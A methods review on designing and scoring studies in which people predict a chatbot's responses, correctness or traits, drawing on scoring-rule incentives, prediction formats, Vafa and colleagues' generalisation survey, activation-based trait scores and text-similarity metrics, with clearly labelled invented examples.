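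Part of the explanation is that misreporting barely lowers the chance of winning. With a true chance of 80%, reporting 80% wins 84% of the time and reporting 70% wins 83% of the time. Reporting 70% is tempting because it raises the chance of winning if the urn is blue, which is unlikely, from 36% to 51%. The loan question has the same problem, since a participant who reports (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) instead of her true (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) lowers her chance of winning only from 77% to about 76%.

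This bias can shrink the differences between groups. Suppose regular users of a chatbot are 90% sure of an answer, newcomers are 60% sure, and everyone's report moves a third of the way towards 50%. The reports will be about 77% and 57%, so a real gap of 30 points shrinks to 20. Danz and colleagues saw something similar when they repeated a well-known study of gender and competition. Men were more confident than women when participants didn't see the figures, as in the original study, but the gap disappeared when participants saw them. In a prediction study, the researcher wouldn't notice the distortion, because they don't know what participants truly believe.

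*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias towards the centre, but it reanalyses the original data, so it can't show whether other participants would behave the same way. It is also unclear whether paying participants by such rules is worthwhile online. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules gave better data than improper ones, and both gave better data than no payment. However, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which the more complex methods did not always do better than simply asking people. A sensible compromise is to use a proper rule, tell participants truthfully that honest reports give them the best chance of the prize, and leave the formula off the screen.

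Prizes for the top scorers are a bad idea even if the underlying score is proper, because participants can improve their chances of winning by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten participants all believe (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the one with the lowest loss on the loan question wins a prize, with ties broken at random. If all ten are honest, each has a 10% chance. If one of them instead puts 100% on "no", her expected loss rises from 0.46 to 0.60, but her chance of the prize rises to 70%, because she beats everyone whenever the model answers "no". If all ten put 100% on "no", each is back to a 10% chance, and one of them can gain by moving her 100% to "lend on conditions", even though she thinks that answer is unlikely. She then wins alone 20% of the time and ties with the other nine another 10% of the time, for a total chance of 21%.

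Using more prompts reduces the role of luck and weakens the incentive to gamble, but some incentive remains, especially for participants who think they are behind. Researchers should pay each participant based only on that participant's own score.

### Ticking the points a response will contain

Participants can click an answer or assign probabilities only if there is a short list of possible answers, which works for advice about a loan but not for a summary or a long medical reply. For responses like these, a prediction study could borrow from Limpijankit and colleagues, whose method checks a response for one point of content at a time. Participants could get a list of such points and tick those they expect in the response.

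The researcher has to make the list. Limpijankit and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo break each explanation into points. Their annotators judged this correct for 96% of the explanations of news summaries, but for only 57% of those about medical advice. In one case, it listed "possible heat-induced asthma" as a symptom when it was a possible cause. Someone also has to decide which points the actual response contains. Annotators could accept looser wording, such as "below normal levels" for a particular haemoglobin value, but they still disagreed fairly often. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.54 for news and 0.74 for medical advice, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

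Advice is also harder to predict than a summary, because a small change in the question can alter the content completely. Limpijankit and colleagues give the example of someone who has chest pain during exercise. A model might tell them to warm up properly, but if they also mention a new supplement that contains a lot of caffeine, it might tell them to stop taking the supplement. The loan question is more like this case than a news summary, since one extra detail about the friend could change most of the points.

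An invented list for the loan question might have six points: the first 200 dollars are still unpaid, a second loan could strain the friendship, lend only what you can afford to lose, put the terms in writing, ask what the money is for, and offer other help. The reference response from the loan trial contains only the first two. A participant who ticks the first three points gets five of the six boxes right, one who ticks nothing gets four, and one who ticks everything gets two. A researcher can keep blank answers from scoring so well by choosing points so that about half appear in the reference response. She can also report hits and false ticks separately, which would show that the first participant had two hits and one false tick, while the one who ticked nothing had no hits.

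Ticking items on a list takes less effort than writing a prediction, and it captures reasons that choosing a verdict leaves out. But participants can't record anything missing from the list, such as a joke or a warning about scams. The items also give participants more hints about the response than a list of verdicts does. A participant may tick "put the terms in writing" because it sounds sensible, although she would never have thought of it herself.

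### Writing the expected response

Free writing avoids all these hints. The oldest related method is the cloze test, which Taylor introduced in 1953. In it, people fill in missing words. *Probabilistic Predictions of People Perusing* (Hao, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2020) used data from a version in which 272 people saw the beginnings of sentences from newspaper editorials and typed the next word. Each word received about 25 predictions, and the share that were correct is the word's cloze probability.

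This number describes the word rather than the person guessing it, so cloze tests are useful for measuring how predictable a text is. They are less useful for testing whether people know a particular model. A participant who reads "I would hold" and types "off" has shown that she knows English. To test what participants know about the model, a researcher has to ask them to predict larger units and give them only the prompt.

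*Information Theory of Meaningful Communication* (Sivan and Tsodyks, 2024) is the closest published example with larger units, although its participants predicted stories told by people rather than a model's responses. The stories were 20 spoken accounts of personal experiences, many about danger or death, recorded in interviews and divided into 1,132 clauses. Sivan and Tsodyks sampled 535 clauses that had some preceding text and asked ChatGPT to guess each one from the story so far, and it got the meaning of 31 right.

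They then gave only those 31 clauses to 13 online participants, each of whom tried to predict 14 or 17 of them. They told participants that a prediction only had to convey "essentially the same meaning" as the real clause. Every prediction was wrong for 8 of the clauses. Each of the other 23 was predicted correctly by at least one person, and usually by two to four of the six or seven who tried. The published counts add up to 71 correct predictions out of 193, or about 37%.

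That figure is low, given that the researchers had selected the clauses because they were guessable, and Sivan and Tsodyks think that people could not guess the vast majority of clauses in any reasonable number of attempts. They suggest that ChatGPT may have done better on the 8 clauses because it had seen the stories in its training data. The study didn't measure how well people predict a chatbot, whose advice may be more uniform than the turns in someone's life story, but it suggests that many predictions written freely will miss completely. The task is also slow, taking the median participant 40 minutes, or roughly two and a half minutes per prediction, including the time to read the stories.

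Asking participants to write out the full response they expect can capture things that no other format does, such as tone, length and the order of the points. But people leave things out. If a participant doesn't mention a point, she may not have expected the model to make it, or she may have got tired of typing. Chatbot responses often run to several paragraphs, and few participants will write that much for each of 20 prompts.

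Asking for a verdict plus a reason, as Yakura and colleagues did, is usually the better choice. The participant picks or types the advice she expects, then writes the main reason she thinks the model will give. This takes well under a minute, but her answer doesn't cover any further reasons or the response's style. Someone also has to judge whether the written reason matches the response, which is much harder than counting clicks.

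### Picking the real response out of decoys

In the last format, the participant sees the loan question with four responses and picks the one the model wrote. This is quick, and it uses the actual text, so she can draw on everything she knows about how the model writes. Strictly speaking, it isn't prediction, because she sees the response before she answers.

When participants have to pick the model's real response from a set of decoys, what the task measures depends almost entirely on the decoys. If they come from other models, participants may succeed by recognising a common phrase or frequent bullet points, without knowing what advice the model gives. If the researcher writes them, participants may notice that they sound human. Decoys from the same model are useful only if they differ in content, because otherwise the model could just as well have given any of them. For a study of content,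 the best decoys are probably responses from the same model that the researcher has edited to give different advice, with the length and style kept the same.

Picking a model's response from a list is easier than writing a prediction. To write one, the participant has to think of possible responses and then judge which is most likely. With a list, she only has to judge, and partial knowledge can be enough to choose correctly. If she knows only that the model tends to be cautious about money, and two of the four responses advise against a loan, she can guess between those two and be right half the time, even though she couldn't have written either of them.

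In one clause from Sivan and Tsodyks's study, a woman describes how she went to see her new neighbours on the night they moved in. Four participants wrote similar predictions, for example that she knocked on the door and introduced herself, but the researchers counted these as misses. Those four would very likely have picked the real clause if they had been choosing from a list.

Lucky guesses also raise scores when participants choose from a list. If they choose correctly from four responses 70% of the time, they may know the answer on only 60% of the trials and guess on the rest, since 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70. Scores from choosing among decoys and scores from free writing are therefore on different scales, so if a study gives each group a different format, researchers can't compare one group's 70% with the other's 37%.

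One group of participants can use several formats in turn, as long as they write first. They can type their predicted verdict and reason, then divide 100 points among the options, then tick items on a list. Seeing the options or the list first would give them ideas for what to write.

### Rules for running the task

The software must lock each prediction before it shows the response. Otherwise people can change what they wrote, or convince themselves that they had expected the response. Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023), in *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, used a procedure that is easy to copy. Their 100 participants typed and submitted the next word of a story, and saw the correct word only after submitting, and only if they had been wrong. Researchers who don't want participants to learn about the model during the task should hold back all the responses until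 the end.

Written predictions need a length limit. Without one, a participant can write "probably no, but it might suggest a written agreement, or say that it depends" and claim to be right whatever the model responds. A limit of 25 words would leave enough room for the reference response in the loan trial, which has 21. The instructions should also require a single verdict, because a hedge such as "no, or yes with conditions" is well under 25 words.

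The researcher then has to decide whether participants may answer "I don't know". If they may, cautious people will skip the hard prompts and look more accurate than they are. Suppose one participant answers all 20 prompts and gets 11 right, while another answers only 12 and gets 9 right. The second is right on 75% of the prompts she answered, against 55% for the first, but she makes fewer correct predictions. For the language models that acted as judges, Hong and Roth reported the guess rate and the accuracy on attempted questions alongside overall accuracy. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* scored people only on questions where the model's explanation made a guess possible. This is reasonable for testing explanations, but it would leave out many of the prompts that matter in a study of what people know.

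Requiring participants to guess is usually better than letting them answer "I don't know", because they then all make predictions for the same prompts. Participants should give a probability with each prediction, so that the researcher can see which predictions were blind guesses. If they divide points among options, they don't need an "I don't know" button, since they can split the points evenly.

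The hardest problem is stopping participants from asking the model. Online participants can paste the loan question into a chatbot and copy the answer, and payment for accuracy gives them a reason to. Sivan and Tsodyks told participants not to use AI assistants "or any other trick", but participants can ignore such an instruction. Vaidya and colleagues gave people 10 seconds per word, which leaves little time to cheat, but people need longer than that to write a verdict and a reason.

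Researchers can show the prompt as an image, block pasting into the answer box and record when participants leave the page. None of this stops participants from consulting the model on a phone, so high-stakes studies should take place in a supervised room. In online studies, researchers can also check written predictions for phrases suspiciously close to the model's responses. Checking the predictions can also catch participants who have stopped trying. One of Sivan and Tsodyks's participants began to re-enter earlier predictions word for word halfway through, and the researchers removed the copies from the analysis.

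## Predicting correctness or character instead of content

In some studies, participants predict only whether the model will answer correctly, or how strongly its responses will show a trait such as empathy or flattery. They make these predictions before seeing the response, unlike people who rate their confidence in an answer they have just read. But they can be right without having any idea what the model will write.

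### What a coarser target gains and loses

The main advantage is speed. A participant can state a probability or move a slider in seconds, and if every question has one correct answer, a computer can do the scoring. In the largest study of this kind, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), the median participant made 15 pairs of predictions in 12 minutes, or under a minute per pair. Sivan and Tsodyks's participants needed about two and a half minutes for each written prediction.

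When people predict only correctness or character, very different responses can count as the same. Suppose another invented prompt is "My friend borrowed 200 dollars and has repaid 75. How much is still owed?" The correct answer is 125 dollars. "135 dollars" and "nothing" are both wrong, although "nothing" would cost the user far more money.

The original loan question has no correct answer, so participants can't predict whether the model will answer it correctly. They can predict a trait of the response, such as how empathetic it is, but that leaves out the advice. "I'm sorry, that's an awkward position to be in, and I wouldn't lend it" could get the same empathy rating as "You're clearly a caring friend, so go ahead."

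### Generalising from one answer to another

Vafa and his co-authors wanted to know how people decide what to use a model for when they have seen only a little of what it can do. In an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*, someone who sees a model invert a matrix may assume, perhaps wrongly, that it can also do simple arithmetic.

In each trial, a participant read a question *x* and stated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. She then saw how a model had done on a different question *x′*, and could revise her estimate. The survey didn't name any model. If *b* is her stated probability, the change in her belief is:

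Δ = *b*(*x*|*x′*) − *b*(*x*)

Suppose she gives the model an 80% chance of answering the repayment question correctly. She then sees that it got an easy subtraction wrong and lowers her estimate to 55%. Her Δ is −25 percentage points.

The researchers took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, MMLU (school and professional subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks chosen to be difficult for language models). In a pilot, most random pairs of questions left people's beliefs unchanged. To avoid collecting thousands of examples with no change, the researchers ran the survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and showed more of those pairs in the next stage. Most of the 18,972 examples came from this process, so they overstate how often a single answer changes what people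 think.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT to model how people generalise, and tested it on 492 new pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Its AUC was 0.81, meaning that when one pair had changed most people's beliefs and another hadn't, BERT gave the first a higher probability of change 81% of the time. Chance is 50%. A simpler model based only on whether the earlier answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised that to 0.69. So people generalise in fairly regular ways that depend on the content of the questions. GPT-4 reached only 0.64, but it had ten examples in its prompt while BERT was trained on 18,480, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are worse at predicting how people generalise.

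Failures changed beliefs more than successes did. For random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change in belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The question's difficulty also seems to matter. A correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to raise people's expectations of the model on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. One participant explained a judgement by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

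### Whether more capable models mislead people more

A better model can do worse in practice if people use it for tasks it can't do. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. With ten questions of each type, a user who correctly judges the weaker model gives it only the arithmetic and gets all ten right. If he assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, he gives it all 30 questions and gets 20 right, or 67%.

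To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored beliefs against the answers of eight models. For each pair of questions, the score is:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, *b* is the belief that it will, and α is the weight on wrong answers. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only if her belief is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 that threshold is 50%, and with α = 99 it is 99%. The researchers divided the average score by its maximum, so 1 is the best possible result. These are the results for three of the eight models:

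| Threshold | α | GPT-4 | Llama-2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.569 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.408 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 19 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 99 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%, where the much weaker Alpaca was best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. A plausible explanation is that when a model is usually right, people become more confident in it generally, including on the questions it will get wrong.

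The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the headline suggests. No participant judged GPT-4 or Alpaca. Instead, BERT estimated what people would have believed for 500 sampled pairs of questions. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt (1 − *b*) about questions that the model got wrong. Scores of 0.379 and 0.392 both imply an average belief of a little over 60% on those questions, so the averages for the two models differ by a few percentage points at most. With another measure of error, GPT-4 again came last at 99% but first at 95%.

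GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold is also ambiguous. Someone who knew nothing about any model and said 60% every time would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 on a model that is right 80% of the time, but 0.48 on one that is right 40% of the time. People can therefore score higher on a model just because it is right more often, even if they don't understand it any better.

A smaller experiment in the same paper compared how well people judge models and other people. Participants saw answers to chemistry and logic questions, and knew that each came from either a person or an AI system, but not which. When they were at least 70% confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had written it, and when their confidence was below 30%, it was wrong more often if a person had. A difference in overall accuracy can't explain both results, so people seem to generalise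 better about other people. But the experiment included only 15 human answerers and two kinds of question.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) deals with differences in accuracy more directly. Participants estimated the performance of either another person or an AI agent, with a bonus for being close. The agents came from several models, chosen to match the human scores. On one set of art questions, for example, the person got 75.4% right and the agent 77.1%. If participants expect different scores from the two, the difference comes from their beliefs about AI.

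### Evidence since 2024

No one seems to have directly replicated the 2024 survey with newer models. This gap matters because GPT-4 and Llama-2 date from 2023, and many more people have used chatbots since then. Vafa and colleagues recommended collecting new examples over time, since people's generalisations may change as they learn what models can do.

Related experiments support parts of the account. In laboratory experiments reported in *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found that people judge an AI system by what is hard for humans, and treat a failure on a task that is easy for humans as strong evidence that the system is bad overall, although it needn't be. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that a 10-point higher belief in a model after one task raised the starting belief for the next task by about 3 to 4 points, even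 when the tasks were unrelated. This seems to conflict with the 2024 pilot, in which most random pairs changed nothing. Perhaps a whole task is enough to shift beliefs about an unrelated subject, but a single answer is not.

Researchers have also tried to teach people where models fail. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) compared participants' predictions of failure before and after they learned some typical failure patterns. Participants learned that models tend to do well on questions related to sociology, and the paper suggests that they may have overgeneralized this to questions about moral scenarios.

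Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes a statistical "ability profile" that predicts how well an AI model will do on unfamiliar tasks. A study of human predictions could compare them with predictions from such a profile to see how much of a model's pattern of errors is predictable at all.

### Predicting a chatbot's character

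Two studies from the MIT Media Lab asked people to predict a chatbot's traits. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) had 80 online participants write a system prompt for a chatbot that would support people through difficult times. Before chatting with it, participants predicted its score from 0 to 10 on each of eight scales, one of which ran from sycophantic (flattering and too ready to agree) to honest.

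The chatbot ran on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers computed the chatbot's actual traits from the model's activations as it processed the system prompt. They split each scale in two so that, for example, "formal" and "casual" had separate scores. This gave 16 traits, but no prompt produced any "toxic" score, so they analysed the other 15.

Predictions correlated positively with the scores for all 15 traits. For empathy the correlation was 0.68, so people who expected a more empathetic chatbot had usually written a prompt with a higher empathy score. But for 11 of the 15 traits, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. Participants expected the chatbot to be more encouraging, honest and humorous than it was, and less serious and sycophantic. Karny and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias. Participants also made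 two smaller errors in the pessimistic direction, slightly underestimating how respectful the chatbot would be and overestimating how antisocial it would be.

The 11 errors also represent fewer than 11 separate mistakes. A participant who rates the chatbot as too casual will automatically rate it as not formal enough, and both count as errors. All 11 come from the same eight ratings.

### Getting the order right and the level wrong

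This pattern of results is possible because a set of predictions can be good in two different ways. Discrimination means getting the order right, for example by giving higher predictions to the more empathetic chatbots. Calibration means getting the level right. Suppose, in an invented example, that four different system prompts lead a model to answer the loan question with different amounts of empathy, and that Ana and Ben predict the amounts:

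| System prompt | Measured empathy | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with measured empathy | | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Typical error (RMSE) | | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Ana's correlation is perfect and every level is wrong. Ben is much closer on average, but he has no idea which prompt makes the model more empathetic. The last row is the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. Its square has two parts:

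RMSE² = (average error)² + variance of the errors

For Ana this is 0.5² + 0 = 0.25, so her whole error comes from expecting too much empathy everywhere. For Ben it is 0 + 0.015, where the first term is 0 because his average is exactly right. Reporting the correlation, the average error and the RMSE together would distinguish the two.

Which of these is important depends on the decision being made. Ana could reliably pick the more empathetic of two chatbots and still be a poor judge of whether either was empathetic enough for someone in distress.

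If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a participant who gives every question a 60% chance of being answered correctly is perfectly calibrated but doesn't identify which questions the model will fail. A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell these questions apart, so a good score alone doesn't show which one a participant has.

### Predicting from a system prompt

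*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), the other Media Lab study, used a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had 246 participants. This time the researchers wrote the system prompts, one describing an obedient assistant and the other a bold, opinionated chatbot willing to play any character.

Participants read the prompt and rated six traits from −10 to +10: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. Then they chatted with the model for ten minutes and rated it again. Everyone did this twice, once with each prompt. The researchers rescaled the ratings to run from −1 to 1 and computed each participant's error over the six traits:

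RMSE = √[(1/6) Σₜ (ratingₜ − scoreₜ)²]

In the first session, the average prediction error was 0.57 for the assistant and 0.63 for the role-playing chatbot. An error of 0.6 is about six points on the participants' scale. It is hard to say how bad this is without knowing the error of someone who left every slider at zero. If the six scores were all 0.4 or −0.4, for instance, that error would be only 0.4.

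Chatting with the model didn't help. Afterwards, the average error was 0.64 for the assistant and 0.69 for the role-player, measured against the model's average scores over the conversation. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's outputs isn't enough to understand its underlying behaviour. Another possible explanation is that the scores measure something other than what the replies are like, since ten minutes of reading a chatbot's replies ought to teach people something about how it behaves.

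In the second session, 81 participants again saw only definitions of the traits. Another 85 saw a chart of the model's scores after it had read the system prompt. The remaining 80 saw a chart that updated after every message, a history of each trait, and a signal showing which trait had just changed most. Participants with either chart did better than those with only definitions, by 0.49 standard deviations on predictions and 0.36 on ratings after the chat. Participants with the updating chart also made better ratings after the chat than those with the fixed chart, by 0.32 standard deviations (*p* = 0.037).

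The improvement is weak evidence of understanding, because participants made their predictions with the chart on screen, and it showed the scores that the researchers would use as the correct answers. Karny and colleagues treat this result mainly as a check that people could read the chart. They argue that the ratings after the chat are better evidence, since participants had to combine many changing values into one judgement. This is a fair point, but those who saw the chart still had information about the correct answers that the others lacked. A more convincing test would have people make predictions about a new chatbot without the chart.

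Participants who never saw a chart rated their own ability to predict the model 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale at the end of the study than at the start, though little in their predictions justified the increase.

### Scores taken from inside the model

Both studies took their correct answers from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, but participants read only the text. If the activations and the text disagree, a participant who interprets the text accurately will look badly calibrated.

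The 2026 study built its scores in several steps. For each trait, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. Llama answered 40 questions under all ten prompts, and another language model removed responses that didn't show what the prompt had asked for. The researchers then averaged the activations for each side and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents a direction from, say, unempathetic to empathetic. If *a* is the list of activations at the end of the user's latest message, just before the model starts its reply, the score is:

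*s* = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom is the sum of the squares of the numbers in *v*. For the invented lists *a* = (3, 1) and *v* = (2, 0), the score is (3×2 + 1×0)/(2² + 0²) = 6/4 = 1.5.

To put the traits on a common scale, the researchers divided each score by the most extreme value they could produce with prompts written for the purpose. If the highest value was 3, a score of 1.5 becomes 0.5, but if their prompts had reached only 2, it would become 0.75. The level therefore depends on how extreme the prompts were, while the order of positive scores stays the same. This makes the correlations in the 2025 study easier to trust than its 11 wrong levels. Karny and colleagues also warn that their participants' predictions may have been made to look too extreme by the conversion from coarse ratings,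 which had only five steps on each side of the midpoint.

The scores did pass some checks. Karny and colleagues had Claude write 100 system prompts per trait, requesting levels from lowest to highest, and compared the requested level with the score. R² was at least 0.90 for all six traits, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. In the 2025 study, R² ranged from 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to make things up, to 0.90. Three people also guessed the requested levels for 60 of the newer prompts and were off by about one point on a ten-point scale. In simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the right direction, though by only 0.06 for sycophancy in the assistant.

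This evidence shows that the scores respond to what a prompt asks for, but not that they match what the model then writes, because the human raters read system prompts rather than replies. The language model that filtered responses read the replies, but only to build *v*, not to check the scores from participants' conversations.

One participant in the 2026 study, P224, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and on becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 ignored the chart, called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. But the chatbot's measured empathy score was negative after every message and averaged −0.38. Karny and colleagues present this as a large error by the participant, though they acknowledge that the replies seem supportive on the surface. The score could just as well be wrong. In another participant's conversation,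 the chatbot's score dropped from slightly positive to −0.65 after a question about retirement savings, so the measure may partly reflect the topic, though that participant also found the chatbot "robotic and uncaring".

Karny and colleagues prefer activations because a model might favour pleasing the user over being accurate without this being visible in its reply, and a score based on text would miss it. Users would want to know if that happens, but researchers would first have to show that a high score for hidden sycophancy predicts something people can observe, such as more wrong answers later in the conversation.

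In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations after it had read a question but before it had written anything. They used these activations to predict whether the model's answer would be right, then compared the predictions with the actual answers. The method worked on several new sets of factual questions but did poorly on mathematical reasoning. Activations can carry information about a response before the model writes it, but researchers have to check how much separately for each kind of task.

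For traits, the equivalent check is to have independent readers rate the chatbot's replies on the same scales, without seeing the activation scores. If ten readers had also found P224's chatbot kind, P224 would have been right about the text, and the activation score would have been measuring something else. If they had found it cold, P224 would have misjudged it. A study of what users can predict should use the readers' ratings as its main target and report the activation scores beside them.

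## Measuring how close a written prediction came

When participants predict the content of a response in their own words, researchers need a similarity score, *s*(*ŷ*, *y*), that measures how close each prediction came to what the model wrote. They can base it on the words in the two texts, on numbers that a language model computes for the texts, or on the judgement of a person or another model. These methods can give very different scores to the same prediction. In one study of 240 people, two of the methods ranked different groups of participants first.

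### Word overlap

The simplest measure counts the words that the prediction and the response share. Its usual form is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in the prediction + words in the response)

F1 is 1 if both texts contain exactly the same words and 0 if they have none in common. In the invented loan trial, the response was "I would hold off. Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars, and a second loan could strain the friendship." The participant's prediction, "No, because the first 200 dollars are still unpaid", has 9 words and shares 4 of them with the 21-word response. Her F1 is 2 × 4/(9 + 21) ≈ 0.27.

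Suppose another participant writes, "I would lend it. Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars, but a second loan could save the friendship." This prediction also has 21 words, and 17 of them appear in the response, so its F1 is 34/42 ≈ 0.81. That is three times the score of the prediction with the right advice, even though this one gets the advice wrong.

Word overlap also misses matches in meaning. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which would score 0. Word overlap penalizes short predictions too. A 9-word prediction can't score above 18/30 = 0.60 against the loan response, even if all the prediction's words appear in the response.

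*Revisiting NLI* (Balamurali and Cheng, 2025) compared several measures with human judgements of 3,000 language model answers to factual questions. Annotators judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. F1 matched their judgements only 28.5% of the time, apparently because it classed nearly every answer as wrong. The models had put correct answers inside long explanations, so most of the words in their responses weren't in the reference.

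### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. Developers train embedding models so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the same sum of products as in the activation scores, and each term in the denominator is the square root of the sum of a list's squared numbers. For the invented embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and for (3, 4) and (4, −3) it is 0. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more.

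Cosine similarity between embeddings can score "unpaid" as close to "not repaid", which word overlap can't. But embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, and a prediction with the wrong verdict usually has the right topic, so it can still score high. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) took correct answers and changed only the key fact, for example by naming Madrid instead of Paris as the capital of France. The resulting contradictory pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that added "very well" and 0.98 with its own negation.

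*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) offers the explanation that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In the paper's test material, a reversal and its original had about 72% of their distinct words in common, compared with about 6% for a faithful rewrite and its original. "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", each followed by the same condition, had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

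Embeddings can still contain some information about verdicts. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of nine set-ups gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in about 79 to 90% of comparisons. The set-up from a real product did no better than chance in his tests. These figures are rough because he had only 10 pairs of each type and a single annotator. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that extra training on negated and hedged sentences improves an embedding model's handling of negation. A researcher who wants to use cosine should therefore first test the particular embedding model on reversed verdicts.

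### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Models for natural language inference (NLI) sort pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neutral. *Propaganda AI* (2025) counts two responses as equivalent only if each entails the other. This test suits verdicts much better than cosine similarity does, because "I would lend it" contradicts "I would hold off" no matter how many other words the texts share.

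If the response entails the prediction, everything the participant wrote is true of the response, and if the prediction entails the response, she left nothing out. The loan response more or less entails "No, because the first 200 dollars are still unpaid", but the prediction doesn't mention the friendship, so it doesn't entail the response. A rule that requires entailment in both directions would mark her wrong, along with nearly everyone else who writes a short prediction of a long response. Hoche and colleagues found the same problem with pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris.", to which NLI models gave an average similarity of only 0.29.

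*BALAR* (2026) uses a more lenient rule, under which two texts match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The loan participant's prediction would count as a match under this rule, but so would "Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars", which only repeats the prompt and doesn't predict any advice. Researchers who use this rule therefore need to check separately that the prediction contains a verdict and that the verdict is right.

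In Balamurali and Cheng's comparison, an NLI model agreed with the human annotators on 83.6% of answers, the same rate as GPT-4o. They checked only whether the answer entailed the shorter reference, so extra detail in the answer mattered little. How well NLI works on other kinds of text is less clear. The NLI model Frias tried had an AUC of 0.83 on one set of altered instructions but 0.53 on a separately written set (chance is 0.50).

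### Likelihood under a model

A language model can also measure how likely it would have been to write a given text. For a prediction of *T* tokens, the usual score is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL):

NLL = −(1/*T*) Σₜ log *p*(*ŷ*ₜ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₜ₋₁)

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a written prediction is the average of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives a token after the prompt and the tokens before it. A lower NLL is better. For example, if a prediction has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the NLL is (0.69 + 2.30)/2 ≈ 1.50.

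This score doesn't require anyone to choose a reference response, because it depends on everything the model might have written. But it rewards matching the model's style as much as predicting its answer. A blunt or misspelled prediction with the right advice can easily score worse than a fluent one with the wrong advice.

Very short texts are a particular problem because a model has little context for predicting the start of a text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that a story consisting only of "Silence" scored 6.2 per token with no text before it. Scoring the prediction as a continuation of the prompt reduces this problem. Researchers also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release.

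### Human raters and LLM judges

Human raters can recognise a paraphrase, notice a negation and give credit for a partial match. The main drawback is that rating takes a long time. In Yakura and colleagues' study, 240 participants wrote 2,220 predictions. If two raters each spent 30 seconds on every prediction, they would need 37 hours in total. Raters also disagree about how close is close enough, so they need written rules. They shouldn't know which group a participant was in.

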